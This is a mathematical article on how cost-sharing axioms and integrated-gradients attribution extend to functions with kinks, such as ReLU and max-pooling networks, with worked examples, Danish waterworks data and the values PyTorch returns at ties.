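# Cost-sharing axioms for functions with kinks and jumps, and their use on ReLU networks

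## The axioms and the smoothness they assume

Cost sharing is the part of economics that studies how to divide a joint cost among the goods or people that cause it. For instance, Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) calculated how much of a total transport bill to charge each unit of cargo, depending on its destination. Their method, which others had already used to set telephone rates at Cornell University, comes from *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, a 1974 book by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. It charges each good the average of its marginal cost as output grows from zero to the actual amounts in constant proportions.

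Machine learning later adopted the same formula. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) called it integrated gradients and used it to estimate how much each part of an input, such as a pixel in an image, contributed to a neural network's output.

Uniqueness theorems are much of the reason both fields accept the formula. An author chooses a few axioms, which are properties a reasonable division should have, and proves that only one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies them all. The classical proofs assume that the function is continuously differentiable ($C^1$), meaning that it has a gradient at every point and the gradient varies continuously.

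Many functions of practical interest fail this condition. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common component of neural networks, outputs $\max(y,0)$ and has a corner at $y=0$. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest of several numbers and can have a corner wherever two of them tie. Economists met the problem earlier, and Haimanko (2001) pointed out in *Cost sharing* that a firm that always buys the cheapest combination of inputs typically has a cost function that is not differentiable. A kink is a point where a continuous function has no gradient, so the marginal cost that the formula averages does not exist there.

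### The attribution problem and its cost-sharing twin

Let $F$ be a real-valued function of $n$ variables on a box, and let $x'$ and $x$ be two points in the box, called the baseline and the input. For an image network, the baseline is often an all-black picture. An attribution method $A$ uses $x$, $x'$ and $F$ to assign each coordinate $i$ a number $A_i$, its share of the change $F(x)-F(x')$. In the cost-sharing version, the baseline is zero, $x$ lists the quantities demanded of each good, $F(x)$ is the cost of producing them, and $F(0)=0$. Economists often express the share as a price per unit, $A_i/x_i$.

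For example, the product $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ rises from 0 to 1 between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but increasing only one coordinate from $(0,0)$ leaves it at 0. Along the straight line between the two points, both coordinates equal $t$ at time $t$. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2=t$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is $1/2$. The same holds for $x_2$, so the shares are $(1/2,1/2)$.

Another route gives another division. Raise $x_1$ to 1 first, while $x_2$ is still 0, and the product does not move; then raise $x_2$, and the whole increase falls to the second coordinate. The shares are $(0,1)$, and in the opposite order they are $(1,0)$. Every route $\gamma$ from baseline to input, provided it is continuous and piecewise smooth, defines such a rule, the path method of $\gamma$:

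$$A_i^{\gamma}(x,x',F)=\int_0^1 \gamma_i'(t)\,\partial_iF(\gamma(t))\,dt ,$$

where $\partial_iF$ is short for the partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$.

Integrated gradients is the path method of the straight line $\gamma(t)=x'+t(x-x')$, which gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \partial_iF\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt .$$

Integrating the gradient along the line from baseline to input takes more computation than evaluating it at the input, but it captures changes in the output that the gradient at the input can miss. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with a network of one variable and one ReLU, $f(y)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-y)$, which rises from 0 at $y=0$ to 1 at $y=1$ and is flat afterwards. With baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient at the input is zero although the output has risen by 1. The integral includes the slope between 0 and 1, so it gives the correct share, 1.

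A path is monotone if no coordinate reverses direction along it. Averages of monotone path methods are also attribution methods. For $x_1x_2$, averaging the two orders above gives $(1/2,1/2)$, the same as the straight line, but the two methods don't agree in general. For $x_1x_2^2$, the straight line gives $(1/3,2/3)$, while the average of the two orders still gives $(1/2,1/2)$. With $n$ coordinates, the average over all $n!$ orders is the Shapley-Shubik method, which Sundararajan and colleagues set aside for deep networks partly because of how much computation it requires.

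### The axioms

Five properties carry most of the theory.

- Completeness: the shares add up to the whole change, $\sum_i A_i(x,x',F)=F(x)-F(x')$. In economics this goes by the name of cost sharing or efficiency.
- Linearity: the shares of a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their shares, $A(x,x',\alpha F+\beta G)=\alpha A(x,x',F)+\beta A(x,x',G)$. Additivity is the version for plain sums, $\alpha=\beta=1$.
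- Dummy, also called sensitivity(b): a coordinate on which the function does not depend has a zero share. If $\partial F/\partial x_i\equiv 0$, then $A_i(x,x',F)=0$.
- Non-decreasing positivity: no share is negative when the function never falls on the way. If $F(\gamma(t))$ is non-decreasing in $t$ for every monotone path $\gamma$ from $x'$ to $x$, then $A_i(x,x',F)\ge 0$ for every $i$.
- Implementation invariance: two programs that compute the same function have the same shares. If $F(y)=G(y)$ for all $y$, then $A(x,x',F)=A(x,x',G)$.

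Every cost-sharing rule satisfies implementation invariance, because the rule takes the cost function itself as its argument. The axiom can fail for methods that pass scores backwards through the layers of a network. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two of these, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, can assign different shares to two networks with identical outputs.

For differentiable functions, linearity and dummy together imply that the $i$th share $A_i$ depends on $F$ only through $\partial F/\partial x_i$. This is a lemma in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022). Suppose two differentiable functions $F$ and $G$ have the same partial derivative with respect to $x_i$. Their difference does not depend on $x_i$, so its $i$th share is zero by dummy, and $F$ and $G$ have the same $i$th share by linearity. The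 other axioms determine which functionals of the partial derivative are allowed.

### Two uniqueness results for smooth costs

The more general of the two results describes a whole family of rules. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. The theorem has four standing hypotheses, which Lundstrom and colleagues spelled out:

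1. the baseline is zero and $F(0)=0$;
2. $F$ is non-decreasing in each coordinate;
3. $F$ is continuously differentiable;
4. the rule assigns only non-negative shares.

Within this setting, a rule satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy if and only if it is a mixture of monotone paths. That is, for each $x$ there is a probability measure $\mu^x$ on the monotone paths from 0 to $x$ such that, for every cost function $F$ in the class,

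$$A(x,F)=\int A^{\gamma}(x,F)\,d\mu^x(\gamma).$$

The weights may change with $x$ but not with $F$, so a rule that picked a new path for each cost function would not have this form. In a working paper, Friedman described the mixture as a possibly infinite convex combination. The straight line and the Shapley-Shubik average both belong to the family, so these axioms alone do not uniquely determine integrated gradients.

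Two papers of 1982 had narrowed the choice to one rule by assuming more. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, and independently Mirman and Tauman (1982), in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, characterised the Aumann-Shapley prices

$$p_i(F,a)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(ta)\,dt ,$$

where $a$ is the vector of demands. Multiply $p_i$ by $a_i$ and the result is the integrated-gradients share with baseline zero. On continuously differentiable costs with $F(0)=0$, these are the only prices that satisfy completeness, additivity and positivity together with two conditions on how goods enter the cost: consistency (goods that matter only through their sum have the same unit price) and rescaling invariance (a change of units does not change a share).

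### Where the proofs use the gradient

Smoothness enters this theory at three points. The first is the definition of a path method, which integrates $\partial F/\partial x_i$ along a path $\gamma$. This derivative must exist at $\gamma(t)$ for all times $t$ except a set of total length zero. The one-ReLU network above has no derivative at $y=1$, but the path reaches that point only at $t=1/2$, so the integral is unaffected. If $F$ is $C^1$, the condition holds on every path. Otherwise, the derivatives can fail to exist along the whole path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that this happens for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the diagonal.

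Completeness also depends on the gradient. The path integrals for all coordinates sum to the integral of $\nabla F(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)$. By the chain rule, this integrand is the derivative of $F(\gamma(t))$ with respect to $t$, so the integral is $F(x)-F(x')$, as the fundamental theorem for line integrals states. The chain rule splits the rate at which $F$ changes along the path into a sum of contributions from the coordinates. At a kink, $F$ may still change at a definite rate along the path even though this decomposition is unavailable.

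Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for functions that are "differentiable almost everywhere". In a footnote they defined this to mean that $F$ is continuous and its partial derivatives are discontinuous only on a set of measure zero. Networks made of sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling satisfy the condition. But a line has measure zero in $n$-dimensional space when $n\ge 2$, so the condition allows a path that consists entirely of kinks.

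The uniqueness proof requires smoothness at a less visible step. This step is easy to isolate in Samet and Tauman's (1982) *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, which starts with a single good. Additivity and positivity make the good's price a positive linear functional of the marginal cost $F'$. By the Riesz representation theorem, this functional is an integral of $F'$ against some measure on the interval, and completeness forces that measure to be uniform.

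From one good they passed to polynomials in several. Every polynomial is a linear combination of powers of the form $(n_1x_1+\dots+n_mx_m)^l$, with whole-number coefficients $n_j\ge 0$. Apart from the choice of units, each such power is the cost of a single good, so its prices follow from the one-good case. The example from the beginning fits in one line:

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\left[(x_1+x_2)^2-x_1^2-x_2^2\right].$$

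The axioms give the first good's share of the cost $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ without any integral. At that point $(x_1+x_2)^2$ is 4, and each good's share is 2 because the goods enter only through their sum. The cost $x_1^2$ is 1 and is assigned entirely to the first good, while $x_2^2$ is assigned entirely to the second. Since $(x_1+x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2$, the first good's share of $x_1x_2$ is $\tfrac12(2-1-0)=\tfrac12$.

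To extend the formula from polynomials to all smooth functions, Samet and Tauman measured the size of a function $H$ by the largest value of $|\partial H/\partial x_i|$ over the box and over all coordinates. If this size is at most $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon(x_1+\dots+x_m)+H$ and $\varepsilon(x_1+\dots+x_m)-H$ are both non-decreasing, so by positivity their shares are non-negative. By completeness and dummy, the linear part contributes $\varepsilon x_i$ to the $i$th share, so $|A_i(H)|\le\varepsilon x_i$. Two functions with nearly equal gradients everywhere therefore have nearly equal shares. For any $C^1$ function on the box, there is a sequence of polynomials whose gradients converge uniformly to its gradient, meaning that the largest error over the box tends to zero. The polynomials' shares then converge to the function's shares, so the formula also holds for the $C^1$ function.

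No such sequence exists for a function with a kink. A uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous, so if the polynomials' gradients converge uniformly, the limiting function is $C^1$. For example, the ReLU's slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. Suppose a continuous function $g$, such as the derivative of a polynomial of any degree, stays within $e$ of this slope on both sides. Then by continuity $g(0)$ is at most $e$ and at least $1-e$, so $e$ is at least $1/2$.

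Could one settle for polynomials that approximate the values of $F$ and ignore the gradients? Such polynomials exist for every continuous function on a box, but closeness in value gives no control over the shares. Consider

$$h_n(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac1n\sin\bigl(n(x_1-x_2)\bigr).$$

The function $h_n$ never exceeds $1/n$ in absolute value. On the diagonal its gradient is $(1,-1)$ for every $n$, so its integrated-gradients shares from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ are always 1 and $-1$. Adding $h_n$ to a function therefore changes its values by at most $1/n$ but moves one unit from the second coordinate's share to the first's.

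Uniform approximation of gradients no longer determines the shares of a kinked function from those of smooth functions, so uniqueness for kinked functions needs another proof. This does not produce a second rule that satisfies the axioms on those functions.

### From cost functions to deep networks

Sundararajan and colleagues used Friedman's theorem to claim that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They offered no separate proof, reasoning that cost sharing is the same mathematical problem as attribution with the baseline fixed at zero.

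Lundstrom and colleagues compared the hypotheses with the functions that deep networks compute and found a mismatch with each hypothesis. Most of these mismatches could be repaired.

| Cost-sharing theorem | Deep networks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline is zero | Any baseline $x'$ | Shift the coordinates and reflect those that decrease |
| $F(0)=0$ | $F(x')$ can be any number | Subtract the constant $F(x')$ |
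| $F$ is non-decreasing | $F$ can rise and fall | Add a steep enough linear function |
| Shares are non-negative | Shares can have either sign | Assume non-decreasing positivity |
| $F$ is $C^1$ | ReLU and max create kinks | None of the above helps |

Non-decreasing positivity is on the list because the 2017 claim is false without it, if "path methods" means mixtures of monotone paths, as it does in the theorem cited. Lundstrom and colleagues again used the product $x_1x_2$, now with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The path that goes through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$ gives the shares $(1,-1)$. Its path method satisfies all four axioms of the claim, but no mixture of monotone paths gives a negative share here, because the product is non-decreasing on the unit square. In cost sharing, the fourth hypothesis excludes such rules by requiring non-negative shares. That hypothesis is unusable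 for networks, because a network's output can fall between baseline and input, and some shares must then be negative. Non-decreasing positivity requires non-negative shares only for functions that never fall.

With this axiom added, Lundstrom and colleagues proved the theorem for $C^1$ networks: a rule satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is a mixture of monotone paths. They first show that only the values of $F$ in the box between baseline and input matter. They then shift and reflect the box so that the baseline becomes zero and every coordinate increases towards the input, and subtract the value of $F$ at the baseline. Because the gradient is continuous on the closed box, it is bounded, so for some vector $c$ the function $F(y)+c\cdot y$ is non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem applies to this sum. Dummy and completeness fix the shares of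 the linear part, and subtracting them gives the result for $F$.

Adding a linear function would also work for a ReLU network, since the network's slopes are bounded on the box. But the sum would keep all the network's kinks, so it would still be outside the class of functions for which Friedman's theorem holds. Networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh or swish, are in that class after the repairs, but a single ReLU or max-pooling layer can take a network out of it.

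## Crossing a kink and running along one

The classical uniqueness theorems don't cover networks with ReLU or max-pooling layers, but integrated gradients usually still has a definite value for them. Whether it does depends on how long the path stays on the kinks. A path *crosses* kinks if it spends zero total time on them, for example by meeting them only at a few isolated moments, and *runs along* them if the total time is positive. Crossing causes no problem, because a set of times of length zero doesn't affect an integral. If the path runs along a kink, the gradient in the formula may be undefined for part or all of the path.

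### Derivatives in space and derivatives along a path

Networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling are Lipschitz on a box. This means that for some constant $K$,

$$|F(y)-F(z)|\le K\,\lVert y-z\rVert \quad\text{for all } y,z,$$

so the output never changes faster than at rate $K$. A Lipschitz function can have kinks but no jumps, which a later section treats separately. It is easy to run together three facts about its derivatives:

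- In space, $F$ has a gradient at almost every point. This is Rademacher's theorem, and "almost every" refers to volume.
- On a particular path, $F$ may have no gradient at any point, because a path has zero volume in two or more dimensions.
- As a function of time, $F(\gamma(t))$ is Lipschitz too. It therefore has a derivative at almost every $t$, and the integral of that derivative is $F(x)-F(x')$.

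Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, separated these facts to repair the proof of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues had assumed only that $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that this is too weak even with one variable. Cantor's staircase function is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the derivative integrates to 0 instead of 1. The Lipschitz condition excludes the staircase but still allows $\max(x_1,x_2)$, which has no gradient anywhere on the line $x_1=x_2$.

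Their corrected theorem therefore assumes that $F$ is Lipschitz and that $F$ is differentiable at $\gamma(t)$ for almost every $t$. The Lipschitz condition ensures that integrating the rate of change along the path gives the total change, and differentiability lets the chain rule split that rate among the coordinates.

The distance to a straight line is a Lipschitz function that violates the second premise at every point of the line. Alberti and Marchese (2014) gave this example in *On the differentiability of Lipschitz functions with respect to measures*. At almost every point of a smooth curve, a Lipschitz function has a derivative in the direction of the curve, but it may have none in any other direction. Attribution needs the derivatives in the coordinate directions, and none of these is the direction of the line when two or more coordinates change along it.

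### Two functions on the same line

Let the baseline be $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, so that both coordinates equal $t$ at time $t$. The function

$$F(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

has its kink on the line $x_1+x_2=1$, which the path meets only at $t=1/2$. Both partial derivatives are 0 before that time and 1 after it. Each share is therefore $\int_{1/2}^{1}1\,dt=1/2$, and the two add up to the whole change, 1.

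Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the example $\max(x_1,x_2)$. At the point $(t,t)$, raising $x_1$ by a small $h$ raises the maximum by $h$, while lowering $x_1$ by $h$ leaves the maximum at $t$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so the partial derivative does not exist. The same is true for $x_2$, and at every point on the path, since the whole path lies on the kink.

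The function equals $t$ on this path, so it grows at rate 1 and the total change to divide is 1. One-sided derivatives do not divide this change correctly. Integrating the slopes for small increases gives the shares $(1,1)$, which add up to 2, and integrating the slopes for small decreases gives $(0,0)$.

Since $\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$, each of the two functions contains a single ReLU. The kink is perpendicular to the path in the first function and parallel to it in the second.

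The formula does not produce equal shares of $1/2$ for the maximum, though they look natural because the two coordinates are interchangeable. Lerma and Lucas proved that the straight line gives equal shares to interchangeable coordinates that equal each other in the baseline and in the input, but their proof covers only functions that satisfy the two premises above. Software returns numbers in this case because it substitutes some value for the missing derivative, and some cost-sharing rules assign shares at ties by design. Both need justification beyond the definition of integrated gradients.

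### How rare running along a kink is

Suppose $F$ is piecewise linear, and let the hyperplanes $H_1,\dots,H_K$ contain the boundaries of its regions, with $H_k=\{y: w_k\cdot y=c_k\}$. All the kinks lie on these hyperplanes, because $F$ is affine inside each region. On the straight line $\gamma(t)=x'+t(x-x')$,

$$w_k\cdot\gamma(t)-c_k=(1-t)\,(w_k\cdot x'-c_k)+t\,(w_k\cdot x-c_k).$$

The right-hand side is an affine function of $t$. It is zero for every $t$ if both brackets are zero, that is, if the baseline and the input both lie in $H_k$. Otherwise it is zero at most once. So if no single hyperplane contains both endpoints, the line crosses the kinks at most $K$ times and never runs along one.

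If the baseline lies off all the hyperplanes, the line therefore never runs along a kink, for any input. If the baseline lies on some of them, the line can run along a kink only if the input lies on one of those same hyperplanes. There are finitely many, and each has zero volume, so an input drawn from a probability density avoids them with probability one. Even when the input lies on one, the line may not run along a kink, because the kinks of a deep network often occupy only part of a hyperplane.

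A similar argument works for networks that mix ReLUs with smooth layers, provided the smooth layers are real-analytic, meaning they equal their Taylor series near each point. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that the kinks of such networks have zero volume. The kinks lie on surfaces where one of finitely many analytic functions is zero. If an analytic function is zero on a segment of the line, it is zero on the whole line, so any input whose line runs along a kink must again lie in a set of zero volume.

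When the line only crosses kinks, a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of $t$ along it. Its slope can change only where the path enters another region, as *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) explains in an analysis of how outputs respond to finite changes of the input. This makes the integral a finite sum. If the region boundaries divide the time interval at $0=\tau_0<\tau_1<\dots<\tau_M=1$, and $g_{i,m}$ is the constant value of $\partial_iF$ on the $m$th piece, then

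$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\tau_m-\tau_{m-1})\,g_{i,m}.$$

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced an algorithm that finds these breakpoints. Earlier work had approximated the integral from gradients at evenly spaced points. The paper computed exact integrated gradients for three networks on the test images of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, using a black baseline.

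Practitioners often dismiss kinks because an activation function is unlikely to receive an input exactly at its kink. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), a study of how to design network architectures, describes this chance as very small, even in floating-point arithmetic. That is reasonable for one unit and a generic input. However, the argument above holds only if the baseline is off the kinks or the input's position is unrelated to them, and some common models and data meet neither condition.

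### Where the rarity argument fails

Suppose a network has no biases (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums) and its only nonlinearities are ReLUs or max pooling. Then $F(ty)=tF(y)$ for every $t\ge 0$, and all its kinks lie on hyperplanes through the origin, so a zero baseline is on every one of these hyperplanes. On the line from zero to $x$, each unit's input at $tx$ is $t$ times its input at $x$, so no unit switches on or off after the start, and the line can't cross a kink at an isolated point in the middle. If $F$ has a gradient at $x$, it has the same gradient at every $tx$ with $t>0$, and integrated gradients reduces to $x_i\,\partial_iF(x)$. Otherwise, $F$ has no gradient anywhere on the line.

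Sundararajan and colleagues calculated the shares for a function of this kind, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. The first coordinate is smaller along the whole path, so it receives the whole change. With input $(1,1)$, the coordinates are equal along the whole path, so the shares do not exist.

Biases shift most kinks away from the origin, but they do not separate two units that share the same weights and the same bias. This is the normal situation in image networks. A convolutional layer applies one filter $w$ with one bias $b$ to every patch of the image, and a max-pooling layer then passes on the largest response in a small window. Let $p$ and $q$ be the pixel values in two patches whose responses enter the same window. On the way from a black image, the responses at time $t$ are

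$$w\cdot(tp)+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot(tq)+b .$$

If $p=q$, they are equal along the whole path. The black baseline lies on the tie hyperplane because all its patches are alike, and the input also lies on it whenever the image has two equal patches in one window. An area of uniform colour is enough, such as part of an overexposed sky or a printed page. Pixels also take a limited number of values, so exact ties have positive probability, and a density is the wrong model for pixel values.

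A tie matters only if it produces a kink. Lundstrom and colleagues noted in their proof that if two functions coincide on a whole neighbourhood, their maximum equals either of them there and is as smooth as they are. A window of two pixels shows both cases. Let

$$F(x_1,x_2)=\max\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.2),\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.2)\bigr)$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(0.8,0.8)$. The two responses tie throughout. Until $t=1/4$ both pixels are below 0.2, so $F$ is zero on a whole neighbourhood of the path and its gradient is zero. For the remaining three quarters of the time the path runs along a kink. The output rises from 0 to 0.6 in that stretch, so the entire change falls where the partial derivatives are missing.

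A similar case occurs in text models, for which Sundararajan and colleagues suggested the zero embedding as a baseline. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word. Suppose a network applies a filter to one word at a time, ignores word order, and takes the maximum over all positions. If a sentence contains the same word twice, the filter's responses at those two positions are equal along the whole line from the baseline to the input.

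In economics, a cost function estimated from data can have a kink exactly where the path goes. *Applied Cost Allocation* (Bogetoft, Hougaard and Smilgins, 2016) uses data envelopment analysis, a method regulators use to compare firms, to estimate cost functions. The estimate is the largest function that is increasing, convex, consistent with an assumption about returns to scale, and never above the cost of an observed firm. It is piecewise linear, and the most efficient firms lie at its corners and edges.

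Their smallest example has one observation, a firm that produces one unit of each of two goods at a total cost of 1. Under constant returns to scale, the estimated cost of producing $(q_1,q_2)$ is $\max(q_1,q_2)$. The line from zero output to the firm's output lies along the kink, so every point on it belongs to two hyperplanes. If the firm produced slightly more of one good, that good would bear the whole cost.

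The same thing happened in real data. Bogetoft and colleagues used 2011 figures for 210 Danish waterworks to divide each one's operating cost between producing and distributing water. They assumed decreasing returns to scale, under which halving all outputs cuts the cost by at least half. The line from zero ran along an edge for three of the ten efficient waterworks, and each of these had more than one candidate for its Aumann-Shapley prices. One of them, Nordenskov Vandværk, had a cost of about 437,000 kroner. The gradient on one side of the edge assigned about 356,000 kroner (82 per cent) of this to production, and the gradient on the other side assigned about 180,000 (41 per cent). To choose between such candidates, Bogetoft and colleagues proposed ranking the outputs in advance and charging as much as possible to the highest-ranked one.

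None of the 200 inefficient waterworks had this problem. Their costs lie above the estimated function, so they do not determine where its edges run, and the lines from zero to them would follow an edge only by coincidence. The seven other efficient waterworks lie at corners of the surface, but their lines do not follow an edge. For small outputs the estimated function is a cone, and its inner edges pass through the three waterworks that remain efficient under constant returns, which are the same three that had several price vectors.

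### Coordinates that do not move

A missing derivative doesn't matter for a coordinate that has the same value in the baseline and the input. For example, let $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1+|x_2|$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ doesn't exist anywhere on the line between these points, but the formula multiplies its integral by $x_2-x_2'=0$, so the natural share for $x_2$ is zero.

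The axioms give the same answer without a convention for multiplying zero by an undefined number. If two functions agree on the box between baseline and input, their difference and its negative are both zero there, so both are non-decreasing. Non-decreasing positivity makes the shares of both non-negative, and linearity makes the shares of one the negatives of the other's, so all of these shares are zero and the two functions have the same shares. In the example, the box is the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, where $F$ agrees with $x_1$. Dummy and completeness then give the shares $(1,0)$. Likewise, computing the shares for an image requires no derivative with respect to a pixel that is black in both the image and the baseline.

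This also explains why the Shapley-Shubik method is defined for every Lipschitz function. Its paths change one coordinate at a time, so on each leg the partial derivative with respect to the moving coordinate is the derivative of $F$ along the path, which exists almost everywhere. The other partial derivatives are not needed. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, whichever coordinate moves first receives the whole change, so the average over the two orders is $(1/2,1/2)$. The diagonal is therefore a problem for the straight-line method, but not for all path methods.

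### Unstable shares near a kink

Inputs that are merely close to an exceptional one have well-defined shares, but these can be unstable. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that for functions with ReLU or max kinks, integrated gradients may fail to be Lipschitz in the input. Their example is

$$F(x_1,x_2)=|x_1-x_2|$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and the two inputs $(1,1+\varepsilon/2)$ and $(1,1-\varepsilon/2)$, which are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. On the way to the first of these, $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$ at every time after the start. There $F=x_2-x_1$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $-1$, and so is the first coordinate's share. On the way to the other input $x_1$ is larger, and the share is $+1$. (The printed proof has the two signs reversed, which does not affect the size of the jump.)

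| Input | First share | Second share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,1+\varepsilon/2)$ | $-1$ | $1+\varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon/2$ |
| $(1,\,1-\varepsilon/2)$ | $+1$ | $-1+\varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon/2$ |

The output is $\varepsilon/2$ at both inputs, but the first share differs by 2 between them, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The formula is undefined at $(1,1)$, so any rule that assigns shares there and agrees with integrated gradients at the neighbouring inputs must be discontinuous at $(1,1)$.

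Crossing a kink does not cause such jumps. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ and the input $(1,1+\delta)$, the line reaches the kink at time $1/(2+\delta)$, and the first share is $(1+\delta)/(2+\delta)$. This share varies smoothly near $\delta=0$, where it equals $1/2$, because a small change in the input changes the crossing time only slightly.

Moving the baseline slightly off the kink restores continuity, but the shares can remain very sensitive to the input. With baseline $(0.01,0)$, the first coordinate's share of $|x_1-x_2|$ is 0.99 at the input $(1,1)$. At $(1,1.01)$ it is 0, because the line now crosses the diagonal at its midpoint and the contributions from the two halves cancel. In general, let $d$ be the distance from the baseline to a kink's hyperplane, and let $s$ be the distance that the line covers perpendicular to it. The line crosses the hyperplane at time $d/s$, with $s\ge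 d$. If the input moves by a small amount $\eta$, the crossing time can shift by about $\eta/d$, and the factor $1/d$ grows without limit as the baseline approaches the hyperplane.

For functions without kinks, Lundstrom and colleagues proved an explicit bound. Suppose the gradient of $F$ is itself Lipschitz with constant $L$, and $|\partial_iF|$ is at most $M$. If coordinate $i$ ranges between $a_i$ and $b_i$, then for a fixed baseline and any two inputs $x$ and $\bar x$,

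$$|\mathrm{IG}_i(x)-\mathrm{IG}_i(\bar x)|\le\Bigl(M+\frac{|a_i-b_i|}{2}L\Bigr)\lVert x-\bar x\rVert .$$

The term $M$ comes from the factor $x_i-x_i'$ in front of the integral, which changes by at most $\lVert x-\bar x\rVert$. The other term comes from the gradients along the two lines. The points at time $t$ on the two lines are $t\lVert x-\bar x\rVert$ apart, so their gradients differ by at most $Lt\lVert x-\bar x\rVert$, and integrating $t$ from 0 to 1 gives the factor $1/2$. The gradient jumps at a kink, so no finite $L$ exists and the bound does not apply.

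How widely the guarantee applies depends on the architecture. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activation functions as the norm in modern designs. Among the image models it tested, ViT-Base, DeiT3, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use smooth activations, whereas ResNet101 is piecewise linear and MobileNetV4 combines ReLU stages with smooth blocks. Rounding off the kinks of a ReLU network makes $L$ finite, but $L$ can grow in inverse proportion to the width of the rounding, so the bound may be too large to be useful when the rounding is narrow.

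## What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

Integrated gradients is undefined when the path runs along a kink, but a program that computes it still returns ordinary-looking shares instead of an error. This happens because of how machine-learning libraries compute gradients. A network's program is a long sequence of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs, and the library stores a formula for the derivative of each. Automatic differentiation evaluates these formulas at the values reached in the computation and combines them by the chain rule. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but its formula must still return a number there, and in the widely used libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch it returns 0.

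Software estimates integrated gradients by averaging the returned gradients over many points on the line and multiplying by $x_i-x_i'$. If the line only crosses kinks, at most a few of these points lie on one, and their weight in the average shrinks as the number of points grows. If the whole line runs along a kink, every point lies on it, and the shares depend on the values the library uses in place of the missing derivatives.

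### Candidates for the missing gradient

Mathematicians have a standard set of candidates for the gradient of a Lipschitz function at a kink. The *Clarke subdifferential* of $F$ at $x$ contains every limit of gradients at points that approach $x$, and all weighted averages of those limits:

$$\partial^cF(x)=\operatorname{conv}\Bigl\{\lim_{k\to\infty}\nabla F(y_k)\;:\;y_k\to x,\ F\text{ differentiable at each }y_k\Bigr\},$$

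where conv stands for the convex hull. The set is never empty, because a Lipschitz function has gradients at points arbitrarily close to $x$ and those gradients are bounded. If $F$ is $C^1$, the set contains only $\nabla F(x)$.

ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval $[0,1]$. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at a point $(t,t)$ on the diagonal, the gradient is $(1,0)$ on the side where $x_1$ is larger and $(0,1)$ on the other side. These are the only two limits, so

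$$\partial^c\max(t,t)=\{(\lambda,\,1-\lambda):0\le\lambda\le 1\}.$$

The coordinates of every element of the set add up to 1, the rate at which the maximum grows along the diagonal. If a library returns $(\lambda(t),1-\lambda(t))$ at time $t$, the shares from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ are $\int_0^1\lambda(t)\,dt$ and $1-\int_0^1\lambda(t)\,dt$. These shares satisfy completeness, but depending on $\lambda$ they can be any split between $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, inclusive. The vectors of one-sided partial derivatives, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, lie outside the set, which is why they produced sums of 2 and 0.

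PyTorch's documentation gives ordered rules for choosing a single value. If a gradient exists, PyTorch uses it. If the function is convex near the point, it uses the subgradient of minimum norm, which is the shortest vector in the Clarke subdifferential. If the function is concave near the point, it uses the supergradient of minimum norm. For ReLU at zero, the shortest element of $[0,1]$ is 0, and for the maximum of two tied numbers, the shortest vector is $(1/2,1/2)$. PyTorch's elementwise maximum follows this rule. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient of maximum and minimum functions*, a user reports a derivative of 0.5 at a tie, and a reply explains it as the minimum-norm choice.

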